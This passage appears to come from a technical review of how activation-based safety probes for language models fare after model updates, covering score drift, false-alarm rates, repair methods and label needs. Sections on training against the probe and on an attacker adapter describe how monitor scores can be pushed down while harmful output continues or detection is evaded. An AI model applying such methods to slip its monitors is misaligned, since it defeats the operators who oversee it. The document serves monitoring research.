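Results in *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) suggest that the token position a probe reads affects how well it transfers. Laubrock compared six open base models with their post-trained versions, which developers had trained further into assistants. The main task was to judge whether a person or an AI wrote a German text. Probes moved between the two versions lost little performance when they read the tokens of the text, but transferred only partly when they read the last position, where the model produces its answer.

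Laubrock then copied internal states between checkpoints to find where post-training had changed the models' answers, using two models with public checkpoints for each training stage. From the middle layers onward, copying the states at positions after the text transferred the change in answers, while copying the states of the text itself did not. In the lower layers, the text states contributed in one of the two models. Post-training thus seems to alter how a model produces an answer from the text more than how it encodes the text.

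If the same holds for harmful requests, the last token is where fine-tuning changes activations most, and averaging over the user's text might give a more durable probe. This is only a hypothesis, because authorship is a different task from misuse detection. Token position also cannot explain the differences within Duan's benchmark, because all four probes read the same token.

### Pre-training and the stages after it

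Probes can stay useful over long stretches of pre-training, the initial training on large amounts of text. Liu and colleagues trained a probe on OLMo-3-7B after 200,000 steps, and it predicted correct answers with an AUROC of 0.764. On the last pre-training checkpoint, more than a million steps later, the same probe scored 0.751. On Apertus-8B, another open model, a probe's AUROC fell from 0.781 at step 400,000 to 0.743 at step 2,627,000, while a probe trained on that final checkpoint reached 0.786.

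This result is weaker support for ordinary safety probes than it appears. A linear probe for the same property averaged only 0.581, so Liu and colleagues needed a small transformer to read it. A transformer probe has enough capacity to compute a question's difficulty itself, and difficulty changes little between checkpoints. They also tested a probe built as a LoRA adapter on the monitored model's own weights, and its score fell from 0.674 to 0.568 over the same period. They attribute the difference to the adapter's dependence on particular weight values, which keep changing during training.

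After pre-training, developers usually train a model on example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then on preferences between answers, and often by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. In the OLMo family, supervised fine-tuning brings the largest change. As the previous section described, Heidari and colleagues found a large rotation between the base model and supervised fine-tuning in OLMo-3, but almost none between later stages. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) shows the same pattern for OLMo-2-7B, where probe accuracy for information supplied in the prompt rose from 0.787 to 0.953 with supervised fine-tuning and then levelled off.

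That jump is an improvement in what a probe can read. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) likewise found that probes for the truth of statements made fewer errors on every post-trained version of OLMo-3 than on the base model, regardless of how many labels they were trained on. New probes were trained at each stage, so the result does not show whether an old one would have worked. It does mean that a frozen probe can keep its AUROC and still do worse than a refit one would.

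Reinforcement learning often changes activations less. The checkpoints that Tsatsos examined differed little from their base models, but the change is not always negligible. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracked a model through training with a fixed sparse autoencoder, which breaks each activation down into a short list of active features. The overlap between the model's active features and the base model's fell steadily from 1.0 to 0.716. The largest change in any feature was more than four times as great at layer 27 as at layers 6 and 13, so this kind of training may affect probes on late layers more.

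Duan's results suggest that probes need checking after later rounds of fine-tuning as well as the first. Both models in the benchmark were already instruct models when Duan added the adapters, and the adapters still caused a big drop in nearly half the cells. OLMo's later stages continue one developer's general training programme, while an operator's adapter may pull the model towards a narrow task. It is unclear whether this explains why the OLMo results differ from Duan's, because the OLMo studies compared directions and refit probes, while Duan measured frozen ones.

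### Training against the probe itself

The updates described so far did not use the probe in training. A developer can also use a probe's score as the training signal, penalising the model whenever the probe detects something harmful. This training rewards changes to the activations that the probe reads.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compares three versions of this method. The experiments on harmfulness used Mistral 7B Instruct, which has no built-in moderation, and a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct from which the researchers had removed the tendency to refuse. At each of 50 steps the model wrote answers, the probe scored every token of them, and the researchers adjusted a LoRA adapter to reduce the loss

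max(0, 1 + *s*)

averaged over the tokens. A positive score *s* means harmful, so the loss is zero once every token scores −1 or lower. A second term kept the model's answers to benign requests close to the original ones. The researchers either left the probe frozen, updated it from its current weights after each step, or discarded it and trained a new one from scratch each time.

With a frozen linear probe, the loss fell to zero but the models kept giving harmful answers. The main effect was a shift, in the previous section's terms. The scores of harmful and benign answers both moved down along *w* until the probe flagged no harmful answers, but the two groups stayed apart. New probes trained on these models separated the groups as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.88 for both the original and updated Mistral, and 0.89 for the original Llama and 0.90 for the updated one.

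The training made harmful answers much less common when the probe was updated or retrained, though the models seldom refused outright. When asked for a bomb-making tutorial, the Llama model gave a recipe for a "bomb dish", and other answers were garbled. Meanwhile, the probe's direction rotated by up to about 90°. By the cloud formula, a probe frozen in the original direction would do no better than chance after a 90° rotation. New linear probes could still recover the information, reaching 0.87 on Mistral and 0.90 on Llama after training with a continuously updated probe. When the researchers retrained the probe from scratch at every step, however, some later layers became harder to read.

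The 90° angle is weak evidence about ordinary fine-tuning, because here the training pushed against the probe's direction at every step. A developer who does train this way can no longer rely on the probe used in training as a monitor, and needs labelled examples from the updated model to train a new one.

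## How the false-alarm rate moves while the ranking holds

Duan and Tsatsos judged frozen probes mainly by how well they rank prompts. In deployment, the operator freezes the threshold *T* as well. A shift in the scores can then change the error rates while AUROC stays the same, as in the nine-prompt example.

### One ranking, three operating points

Suppose a probe's scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 for benign prompts and another with mean 4 for harmful prompts, both with standard deviation 1. A threshold of 2.326 flags 1% of benign prompts and about 95% of harmful ones. An update then raises every score by 1.3 or lowers every score by 1.3.

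| Change to every score | Benign prompts flagged | False alarms per million benign prompts | Harmful prompts flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 10,000 | 95.3% | 0.998 |
| +1.3 | 15.2% | 152,000 | 99.9% | 0.998 |
| −1.3 | 0.014% | 140 | 64.6% | 0.998 |

AUROC is the same in all three rows, but the operator's workload differs. If there are 1,000 harmful prompts and a million benign ones, about 9% of flags are correct before the update and under 1% after the upward shift. After the downward shift, false alarms nearly vanish, but the probe misses 354 of the 1,000 harmful prompts, up from 47 before the update. The downward shift is probably harder to notice because it doesn't lead users to complain about false alarms.

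Much smaller shifts matter too, because few benign scores lie above a strict threshold and many lie just below it. In this example, adding 0.27 to every score doubles the false-positive rate, and subtracting 0.25 halves it.

In *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (2026), Varshney shifted every constructed score by the same amount, which preserved their ranking but cut accuracy at the fixed threshold from 0.735 to 0.550. Varshney adds that some quantization methods introduce constant offsets, so such a shift could occur in practice. Duan found that quantization barely affects AUROC, but AUROC depends only on ranking, so this finding does not show whether the same threshold still works after quantization.

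### Eighteen cells from public models

Shire and Kim measured how much the false-positive rate changes in real updates. They used 16 pairs of public checkpoints, each an older and a newer version with the same width. They tested two of the pairs on two datasets and the other 14 on one, giving 18 combinations of pair and dataset. The largest models have 9 billion parameters.

For each cell, they trained a linear probe on the older model, using 4,000 prompts, half of them harmful, and averaging activations over tokens. They set *T* to flag at most 1% of a separate calibration set of benign prompts. Then they ran the same test prompts through both models without changing the probe's weights, its standardisation or *T*. With 1,000 calibration prompts, *T* depends on about ten of them, and the result varies with which prompts fall into that set, so they repeated the split 1,000 times and averaged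 the results.

In the study, a probe "fails closed" if its false-positive rate at least doubles, and "fails open" if the rate falls to half or less. The probe failed closed in eight of nine cells in the first phase. In the second phase, it failed closed in two of nine and failed open in one. The table gives ten of the 18 cells.

| Update | Phase | False-positive rate, after ÷ before | Harmful prompts flagged | AUROC |
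|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | 1 | 17.4 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruct | 1 | 6.8 | 41% → 68% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 1 | 3.2 | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to instruct | 1 | 3.1 | 38% → 57% | 0.917 → 0.921 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to instruct | 1 | 1.6 | 37% → 43% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to supervised fine-tuning | 2 | 5.9 | 71% → 90% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
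| Llama-3-8B-Instruct to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2 | 2.3 | 77% → 84% | 0.981 → 0.981 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2 | 1.03 | 74% → 70% | 0.979 → 0.975 |
| Tulu-3-8B, supervised to preference training | 2 | 0.78 | 83% → 78% | 0.987 → 0.986 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 2 | 0.055 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

The first row shows the rise from 1.01% to 15.12% mentioned earlier, the largest in the study. Its ratio is higher than those two averages imply because Shire and Kim averaged the ratios from each split. AUROC moved by at most 0.0058 in each of the 18 cells, and no cell meets Duan's criteria for a stale probe.

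In all ten cells that fail closed, the probe also catches more harmful prompts. But the Mistral probe did not become a better detector. Its AUROC fell slightly, and the operator could also have caught more harmful prompts on the old model by lowering *T* and accepting more false alarms. In the last row, the probe fails open. False alarms almost disappeared and detection fell by half, while AUROC fell by only 0.004. No other cell fails open, so this one is weak evidence of how common such failures are.

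Some of the smaller increases are hard to distinguish from noise, because a threshold that depends on ten prompts misses its target somewhat even on the old model. Shire and Kim also tested across the random splits whether the frozen threshold misses its target by more after the update than before. Of the seven first-phase updates on Aegis 2.0, a public safety dataset, only Mistral and Gemma-2 clearly showed a larger miss at the 1% target. At a 5% target, where the threshold depends on more prompts, six of the seven did.

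A looser false-alarm target makes the ratios smaller but doesn't remove the problem. At a 5% target, five of the 18 cells fail closed and one fails open. The Mistral ratio on Aegis 2.0 falls from 17.4 to 5.2, but the probe still flags about a quarter of benign traffic.

The average false-positive rate can also hide a larger increase on harmless prompts that contain alarming words. Shire and Kim tested the probes on the safe half of XSTest, which consists of such prompts. From Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, two small Microsoft models, the false-positive rate on ordinary benign prompts rose by 17%, but the probe flagged XSTest's safe prompts more than twice as often. An operator who checks only ordinary traffic could miss the larger increase. In Mistral's update from base to instruct, a layer-16 probe went from flagging 5% of XSTest's safe prompts to flagging 48%.

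The problem also occurred with a nonlinear probe. When Shire and Kim used a small neural network with one hidden layer, it failed closed in seven of the nine first-phase cells.

### Why the two phases cannot be compared

Eight of nine cells failed after base-to-instruct updates, compared with three of nine after later updates. Several other things also changed between the phases, so the study does not support the conclusion that base-to-instruct updates are dangerous and later ones mostly safe.

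In the first phase, every update started from a base model, and both the base model and the updated model read the prompt without chat formatting. This is an unusual input for an instruct model, which normally receives a formatted conversation. In the second phase, the instruct models received their usual formatting, and the probe averaged only over the user's words. The first phase mostly used Aegis 2.0, and the second used only WildGuardMix. Shire and Kim also chose the second set of updates, but not the first, by a rule they had fixed in advance.

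Formatting also complicates the second phase. In three of its nine updates, the text around the user's prompt changes along with the weights, and both fail-closed cells are among those three. When Shire and Kim read the last position of the formatted prompt instead of averaging, none of the nine cells failed closed, and two of the three with changed formatting failed open. They also repeated the layer selection for that test, so token position may not be the only cause. AUROC was also less stable in that test. It fell by 0.048 when OLMo-2 went from base to supervised fine-tuning, just short of Duan's criterion for a big drop. Duan's probes read the last token, which may be one reason they lost more AUROC.

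*The Base Case*, an anonymous paper made public in October 2026, does find a difference between early and late updates. It transfers probes between the training stages of OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B, with a threshold set for 5% false positives. According to Shire and Kim's summary, the rankings held but the threshold drifted, though less when the update started from a model that was already post-trained. Shire and Kim's own results agree, since the false-positive rate changed by less than a quarter in all four later training steps of OLMo-2 and Tulu-3. But an operator cannot assume that later updates are safe, because the cell that failed open is an update from one instruct model to another.

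### What the model learns matters more than how long it trains

Shire and Kim compared kinds of training under equal conditions by fine-tuning Mistral-7B v0.1 themselves. They trained LoRA adapters for 25, 100 or 400 steps on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and on two safety datasets, HH-harmless and PKU-SafeRLHF. On a logarithmic scale, the safety adapters moved the false-positive rate five to seven times as far from its target as the Alpaca adapter did. After 25 steps with PKU-SafeRLHF, the rate at the worst layer was 21 times the target, compared with 1.6 times for Alpaca. The HH-harmless data contained some of the test prompts, so PKU-SafeRLHF gives the cleaner comparison.

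In all three cases the damage was greatest after 25 steps, and more training did not make it worse, contrary to what Shire and Kim had predicted. They trained each adapter only once, so the exact order may not be reliable.

The difference between the adapters comes largely from the direction in which they move activations. At layer 12, after 25 steps, the average benign activation moved 51 units under the safety adapter (PKU-SafeRLHF) and 29 under the general one (Alpaca), where a unit is one standard deviation of an activation entry. Both movements were almost at right angles to the probe's direction, with cosines of 0.041 and −0.001. Only movement along the probe's direction affects the score, and this was about 2.1 units towards "harmful" for the safety adapter and almost zero for the general one. Shire and Kim suggest that safety training moves benign prompts towards the probe's harmful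 side, although they have not shown that this is the cause.

Overall similarity between two models is therefore a poor predictor of how much the false-positive rate will change, because it does not specifically measure movement along *w*. Between the two Llama base models, a standard similarity measure, on which 1 means identical up to rotation and scale, was at least 0.993 at every layer, yet the false-positive rate roughly tripled.

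### Explaining the change with a mean and a spread

The bell-curve example moved every score by the same amount. Real updates also stretch or compress the scores, and Shire and Kim propose a "two-moment model" that uses only these two effects. The two moments are the mean and the standard deviation of the benign scores. The calculation has four steps:

1. Score a set of benign prompts with the frozen probe on the old model, and compute the mean *μ*₀ and standard deviation *σ*₀ of the scores.
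2. Score the same prompts on the updated model, and compute *μ*₁ and *σ*₁.
3. Convert each old score *x* into *x*′ = *μ*₁ + (*x* − *μ*₀) · *σ*₁/*σ*₀.
4. Divide the share of converted scores at or above *T* by the share of old scores at or above *T*.

The result is the factor by which the false-positive rate should change. The conversion gives the old scores the new mean and spread but keeps the shape of their distribution, including any unusually long tail.

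Suppose an update moves the mean of the benign scores in the earlier example from 0 to 0.5 and the standard deviation from 1 to 1.2. An old score of 2.0, which was below *T* = 2.326, becomes 0.5 + 2.0 × 1.2 = 2.9, so the probe now flags the prompt. Every old score above (2.326 − 0.5)/1.2 = 1.52 now exceeds the threshold, and the false-positive rate rises from 1% to 6.4%. If only the mean had changed, the rate would have risen to 3.4%.

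Shire and Kim fixed their predictions of the model's accuracy before computing any second-phase evaluation scores. The model's factor was within 1.5 times the true one in 57 of 63 cases (90.5%), which covered the nine updates at seven layers each. A version that used only the shift was that close in 46 cases.

Most of those 63 cells were easy to predict because the false-positive rate hardly changed. In the 22 cells where it changed by more than a factor of 1.5, the full model was close enough in 17 and the shift-only version in nine. Of the 120 such cells in the first phase, the full model was close enough in 103 and the shift-only version in 32. The change in spread therefore accounts for much of the change in the false-positive rate. However, the full model cannot forecast an update's effect, because it needs scores collected after the update.

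This fit suggests that the updates mostly shifted and rescaled the scores instead of erasing or rotating the signal. Shire and Kim's retraining results also support this interpretation. When they trained new probes on the updated models, AUROC typically changed by about 0.002, so the old probes had lost almost none of their ability to rank examples.

### Checks an operator can run

An operator who has kept the benign prompts used to set *T* can run them through the updated model to test for damage without new labels. Shire and Kim built an "estimated-rate check" from the same mean and standard deviation. It assumes the scores follow a bell curve before and after the update, calculates the share of each curve above *T*, and raises an alarm if that share has at least doubled or halved. They compared this check with others on 156 combinations of update and layer from the first phase. On average,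 about 103 of these were damaged, meaning the true false-positive rate, measured on other prompts, had at least doubled or halved.

| Check | Damaged cases flagged | Undamaged cases cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated false-positive rate | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Direct count of stored benign prompts at or above *T* | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Test for any change in the distribution of scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |
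| AUROC rule based on Duan's criteria | 1.9% | 100% |

The AUROC rule raised an alarm in only two of the 156 cases and, unlike the other checks, needs labelled harmful prompts. The third check, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It responds to changes anywhere in the distribution, including those far below *T* that send no prompt across the threshold. This helps explain why it raised an alarm in nearly half of the undamaged cases.

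Counting flags is simpler than the estimated-rate check and works about as well. Neither is exact, and the percentages have no confidence intervals. The estimated-rate check did worst on Qwen2.5's base-to-instruct update, where an average of about three layers were damaged and it flagged one.

Checks on benign prompts also cannot detect a change that affects only harmful ones. Shire and Kim tested this with an attacker who controls the update and trains a small adapter to lower the probe's scores for one category of harm. For one of three categories, the attack cut detection by at least ten percentage points in three of five training runs without triggering either the AUROC rule or the estimated-rate check. A check using 47 to 99 secret harmful prompts per category detected every such case. However, they designed that check after seeing the attacks, and no attacker tried to evade it.

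### Harmful fine-tuning and pruning

The threshold can fail much more severely when someone fine-tunes a model to stop refusing. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained LoRA adapters on 5 to 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. They fitted a probe to each original model's activations, froze it, and ran it on the same prompts in the fine-tuned model.

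After training on 100 examples, the frozen probe's AUROC ranged from 0.750 to 0.995 across six models and 72 cells. Its accuracy at the old threshold ranged from 0.50 to 0.95, and was 0.60 or lower in 49 cells. On equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts, a probe that flags everything or nothing has an accuracy of 0.5. Accuracy tended to be lower where the average score had moved further (rank correlation −0.80). Lee and colleagues measured the size of the movement but not its direction, so their figures do not show whether the probes mostly raised false alarms or missed harmful prompts.

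The high AUROC is also less impressive because a classifier that only counted words scored 0.834 to 0.846 on these prompts, and probes on three base models without safety training scored 0.907 to 0.944. Lee and colleagues conclude that the separation between harmful and benign prompts comes from pretraining, which would explain why the ranking holds even when the model stops refusing.

Pruning, which removes weights so that a model takes less compute to run, may lower the flag rate. *Frozen Input-Harm Probes under Compression*, another anonymous paper from October 2026, tests 2:4 pruning, which sets two of every four weights to zero. According to Shire and Kim, it reports that a frozen probe flags fewer prompts at its old threshold after this pruning. It also finds that a probe can keep its AUROC on a compressed model that no longer refuses harmful requests.

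Compressed scores may explain the lower flag rate. *Investigating Spatiotemporal Redundancy in Video Transformer for Collision Anticipation* (2026) describes a classifier that predicts road accidents from video. Removing half the units in its MLP layers shrank the standard deviation of its scores from 2.51 to 0.84. AUROC fell moderately, from 0.793 to 0.753, but balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) at the old threshold fell from 0.712 to 0.575. If pruning compresses a probe's scores in the same way, fewer of them will reach a high threshold. The comparison is loose because the researchers pruned the classifier itself, not a separate model whose activations it reads.

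### What studies that report only AUROC leave open

A deployed detector can keep a high AUROC after an update and still fail at its old threshold. Tsatsos's evidence that probes carry over from base models to their successors is therefore about the probes' weights, not their thresholds. Shire and Kim point out that, at the default threshold, the transferred probes flagged more of the harmless but alarming prompts on the distilled models. Tsatsos had not set that threshold for a particular false-positive rate.

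The same limit applies to the low failure rates in Duan's benchmark. Duan also reports the share of harmful prompts detected at false-positive rates of 1% and 5%, but not the false-positive rate that the old threshold produces on the updated model. An operator needs that last rate to decide whether the probe can be kept unchanged.

A fall in AUROC does not reliably indicate a change in the false-positive rate at the old threshold either. Across the 156 first-phase combinations, the rank correlation between the loss of AUROC and the change in the false-positive rate was 0.37, with an interval from −0.17 to 0.67. Researchers could report the false-positive and true-positive rates at the old threshold alongside AUROC with little extra work, since they have already run the labelled prompts through both models.

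These results make premise 2 of the argument from portability stronger than the AUROC figures suggested, because an update that leaves the ranking intact can still make a probe unusable. They also weaken premise 3, because when the scores have only shifted or stretched, the direction *w* is still good and the operator may need a new threshold instead of a new probe.

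## Repairing or retraining a probe after an update

Retraining is the most demanding of five remedies for a probe after a model update, and an operator needs it only where the less demanding ones fail. All five require access to the updated model's activations. This qualifies premises 3 and 4, which are that each update obliges the operator to retrain or transfer the probe and that this work is a real burden.

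| Remedy | What the operator runs through the updated model | New labels | What it can restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-set the threshold | stored benign prompts | none | false-positive rate |
| Re-standardise the inputs | the probe's old training prompts | none | false-positive rate, if the scores shifted or stretched |
| Realign the activations | any prompts that also went through the old model | none | ranking |
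| Adjust the weights on a few examples | tens or hundreds of labelled prompts | few | ranking |
| Retrain fully | the whole labelled training set | none for old prompts, many for new responses | whatever the probe can still read |

### Re-setting the threshold

To re-set *T*, the operator scores the stored benign prompts on the updated model with the old probe and chooses a threshold from the new scores by the same rule as before. Shire and Kim did this with 1,000 prompts for each of their nine first-phase cells. On other benign prompts, the average false-positive rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in all nine cells. The operator needs the prompts themselves because their old scores don't show how the probe will score them on the updated model.

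Resetting the threshold did not fully restore the old detection rate in Mistral's update from base to instruct. The probe caught 35% of harmful prompts at the new threshold, slightly less than the 40% it caught before the update. In the cells that did not involve Mistral, detection stayed close to its old level or rose.

A threshold that depends on about ten of 1,000 prompts is also imprecise. By the standard formula for ranked samples, the true false-positive rate will be between about 0.5% and 1.7% in 95% of such re-sets. With 5,000 prompts, the range narrows to about 0.7% to 1.3%. Shire and Kim report averages, which don't show this spread, but an operator who re-sets the threshold once is still exposed to it.

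The stored prompts must resemble the benign traffic the probe will run on. According to Shire and Kim's summary, *The Base Case* reports that resetting the threshold on benign inputs from a different population left the false-positive rate off target. The repair also requires reference data that attackers cannot alter.

An operator who has kept no benign prompts can set the new threshold to flag the same share of live traffic as the old one, such as the top 1.4%. When 1% of the traffic was harmful both before and after the update, this brought the false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.09 times its target. The method works poorly when misuse increases, which is when the operator most needs the probe. When the harmful share rose to 5% after the update, harmful prompts made up most of the flagged traffic. The false-positive rate fell to between 0.12 and 0.31 times its target, and on Aegis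 2.0 the probe caught only 21% to 23% of harmful prompts.

### Re-standardising the inputs

If the probe standardises its inputs, the operator can recompute the stored means and standard deviations on the updated model and keep *w*, *b* and *T* unchanged.

Shire and Kim found that this repair works only if the prompts have the same mix of classes as the probe's training set, which was half harmful. With the original training prompts, the false-positive rate was 1.01 to 1.71 times its target. With traffic that was 1% harmful, the rate was 5 to 10 times its target on Aegis 2.0 and more than 20 times on WildGuardMix. Repairing with this traffic was worse than no repair in eight of nine cells.

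In the earlier bell-curve example, benign scores have a mean of 0 and harmful scores a mean of 4, so a half-harmful training set has a mean of 2, while traffic with 1% harmful prompts has a mean of 0.04. Subtracting 0.04 instead of 2 raises every score by 1.96, which increases the share of benign prompts flagged from 1% to 36% even if the model has not changed.

If an operator only wants to restore the old false-positive rate, resetting the threshold is simpler and more exact than correcting the means. But correcting the means can help in other cases. Shire and Kim report that *Frozen Input-Harm Probes under Compression* used new means on compressed models and recovered most of the lost detection at the old threshold.

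### Realigning the activations

Neither of these remedies corrects a rotated signal. Realignment can do so without labels, in three steps:

1. Run a set of prompts through both models and store each prompt's old activation *h* and new activation *h*′.
2. Find a matrix *A* for which *Ah*′ is as close as possible to *h*, on average over the prompts.
3. In service, multiply each new activation by *A* before the frozen probe reads it.

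Duan writes the result as *h*(*Aφ*(*x*)), where *h* is the probe and *φ*(*x*) is the updated model's activation. For a linear probe, the score is *w*·(*Aφ*(*x*)) + *b*, which equals (*A*ᵀ*w*)·*φ*(*x*) + *b*. Realignment therefore amounts to replacing the probe's weights with *A*ᵀ*w*, which adds no computation when the probe runs. The same map *A* works for every linear probe that reads the same layer and token position. However, the operator needs the old model's activations, and so must keep either that model's weights or a set of activations stored before the update.

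Duan tested this on 216 cells, fitting the maps on separate prompts. He or she tried remedies in order of increasing effort: leaving the probe alone, realigning, recalibrating the scores, fitting a new probe on a few labels, and retraining. A remedy counted as successful if it regained at least half of the lost AUROC or raised AUROC above 0.70. The probe needed no repair in 105 cells, and realignment succeeded in all of the other 111.

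The criterion is lenient, since a probe that has fallen from 0.95 to 0.85 passes at 0.90. The results were much better than it requires. Privacy probes, which needed repair in 51 of 54 cells, had lost 0.13 to 0.15. Realignment brought them back to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates. Harmfulness probes needed repair in 27 of 54 cells and ended at 0.954 to 0.958, slightly above their original 0.951.

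Two controls tested whether the maps capture a real correspondence between the models. One replaced *A* with a random rotation, and the other fitted it on shuffled pairs, matching one prompt's old activation with another prompt's new one. With either control, the probes performed far worse than with no repair. Because realignment always sufficed, the experiment does not show how well the more demanding remedies work.

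Shire and Kim tested realignment on three sets of nine updates each and measured the false-positive rate at the old threshold. They used stored benign prompts to fit a ridge regression map, which can be any matrix but is penalised for large entries, and a Procrustes map, which can only rotate or reflect and so preserves lengths. The table shows how many of the nine updates in each set left the false-positive rate more than a factor of 1.5 from its target.

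| Updates | Ridge map | Procrustes map |
|---|---|---|
| First phase | 9 | 6 |
| Second phase | 9 | 4 |
| Their own LoRA fine-tunes | 9 | 3 |

In the second phase, only three of the nine updates had changed the rate by that much before any repair. The ridge map therefore worsened some thresholds that needed no repair. AUROC met Duan's criteria for a healthy probe in every case, both before and after realignment.

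The two studies are compatible because they measured different things on different probes. Duan repaired probes whose ranking had worsened and judged the repair by ranking alone. Shire and Kim's probes still ranked prompts well, so realignment had no ranking to restore, and they also tested whether it returned scores to their old scale. A map can restore ranking without restoring the scale. Suppose realignment multiplies every score in the bell-curve example by 0.8. AUROC stays at 0.998, but at the same threshold the false-positive rate falls from 1% to 0.2% and detection falls from 95% to 86%.

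Ridge regression tends to shrink its predictions in this way. For activations of 4,096 numbers, *A* has 16.8 million entries, but 1,000 pairs of activations supply only 4.1 million equations. The ridge penalty determines the rest by favouring small entries. Shrinkage is probably not the whole explanation, because Shire and Kim's tests of it had mixed results. As they had predicted, Procrustes maps set the false-positive rate better than ridge maps in most comparisons with a weakly regularised probe, but not with the regularised probes used for their main results.

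An operator can combine the remedies by realigning first and then setting a new threshold on the realigned scores. The benign prompts used to set the threshold should be different from those used to fit the map *A*, because *A* is more accurate on the prompts it was fitted to than on new ones.

Other evidence suggests that realignment will not always work as well as it did for Duan. *Fighting the Drift*, an anonymous paper made public in October 2026, transfers probes across the training stages of OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3-4B. According to Shire and Kim's summary, realignment without labels closed much of the gap between the frozen probe and a refit one, but it sometimes fell short of the refit probe and sometimes did worse than the frozen one. An operator needs some labelled prompts to tell which has happened.

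### Retraining, and what it cannot restore

A refit probe is the usual standard for judging the other remedies. Duan's refit probes typically regained nearly all of the lost AUROC, but retraining can recover only what the updated model still represents where the probe reads. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* follows a model through reinforcement learning on a coding reward. The performance of a probe trained on the base model and then frozen fell from 0.864 to 0.714. Refitting the probe at each checkpoint regained only about half of that loss, with performance still falling to 0.792. The probe in this study read information supplied in the prompt, not harmfulness.

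A retrained probe can also perform poorly because it reads the wrong token. In Laubrock's experiments on authorship, new probes at the last position recovered the information less well after post-training in four of six model families, while probes on the text itself changed little. An operator whose retrained probe is still weak could therefore try other tokens or layers before concluding that the information is gone.

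If a probe judges prompts, retraining it need not require much new labelling. A request for nerve-agent instructions is harmful whichever model receives it, so the operator can run the old labelled prompts through the new model and fit the probe again. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, by Wu and Wei of the University of Washington and Anthropic, states that each new model requires a retrained probe and new labels, but its own experiments train probes on 20 models with the same six labelled datasets. Labels do go out of date if the probe judges the model's answers or predicts whether it will comply, because the old examples show how the old model behaved.

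Other language models can supply many of the new labels. McKenzie and colleagues used GPT-4o to label their evaluation data and checked a sample by hand. They also filtered out ambiguous cases, so their data was easier to label correctly than real traffic would be.

A few examples can improve an existing probe considerably. In one study, researchers trained a probe on synthetic conversations, then trained it further on conversations from the datasets they would test it on. As few as 32 of these additional examples, half of them high-stakes, improved the average AUROC. With more, the probe outperformed a prompted Llama-3.3-70B. The synthetic data still helped even with 256 examples from the test datasets, so an operator gains by starting from the old probe's training instead of discarding it.

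This experiment changed the data but not the model. The method should also work when the model changes, since the operator could start from the frozen weights and train them on a few of the new activations. But although Duan's benchmark includes such a remedy, it was never needed there, so the figure of 32 is not an estimate of what a model update requires.

### How many labels a new probe needs

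*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* measures how a probe's error depends on model size and the number of labels. The error *E* is 1 − AUROC. With *N* for the model's parameters in billions and *D* for the number of labels, the paper fits two formulas:

*E*(*N*) = *A* · *N*^(−*α*)

*E*(*N*, *D*) = *E*(*N*) + (0.5 − *E*(*N*)) · *B* / (*B* + *D*√*N*)

Here *A* is a fitted constant, not the realignment matrix. The first formula gives the lowest error a probe can reach with unlimited labels, and this minimum falls as models grow. In the second formula, the error starts at 0.5, the same as random guessing, and falls toward that minimum as labels are added. For a probe that reads all layers of Qwen2.5 models and judges whether statements are true, the fit gives *A* = 0.15, *α* = 0.22 and *B* = 3,400. The table shows the formulas' results for models of two sizes.

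| Labels | Predicted AUROC, 7.6 billion parameters | Predicted AUROC, 72 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| 1,000 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| 10,000 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| 100,000 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

The table is only a rough guide, because its values typically differ from the measurements by 0.03 and in the worst case by 0.115. It does show that 32 labels are close to useless for training this kind of probe from scratch, whereas McKenzie and colleagues added 32 to a probe that already worked.

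The task matters as much as the number of labels. Wu and Wei made their datasets deliberately hard by pairing texts that differ only in the words that decide the label. On several public safety datasets, by contrast, a simple probe for Qwen2.5-7B was near its ceiling with 32 labels. The model family also matters. *B* falls from 3,400 for Qwen2.5 to 400 for Qwen3.5, and the number of labels needed to close a given share of the gap to the floor falls in proportion.

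A simpler probe can work better when labels are scarce. On Qwen2.5-32B, a linear probe on the last token outperformed the all-layer probe up to about 9,100 labels and did worse beyond that. Formulas fitted on the smaller Qwen2.5 models had predicted that this crossover would occur at 9,300 labels.

A developer could use such formulas to plan a probe before a larger model in the same family is ready. The formulas predicted the next model's error to within 0.02 in 72% of cases and to within 0.05 in 97%. However, Wu and Wei fitted them on base models, while most operators monitor post-trained ones. A developer also cannot use them to work out how many labels the probe needs to catch a given share of misuse at a 1% false-positive rate, because the formulas predict AUROC.

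### Deciding which probes to check first

An operator with many probes may want to know which ones an update has probably damaged before testing any. Duan trained models to predict each probe's loss of AUROC from information available before testing, including the kind of update, the task, the layer, the probe's original accuracy and the distance between the two classes in the old activations.

Duan compared these predictions with a lookup table of average losses in similar past cases. The next table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses, where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is no relation. Each row leaves something different out of the training data, to imitate a case the operator has not seen.

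| Left out of the training data | Lookup table | Trained predictor |
|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.632 | 0.724 |
| One task | 0.617 | 0.669 |
| One model | 0.643 | 0.669 |
| A whole kind of update | 0.581 | 0.717 |

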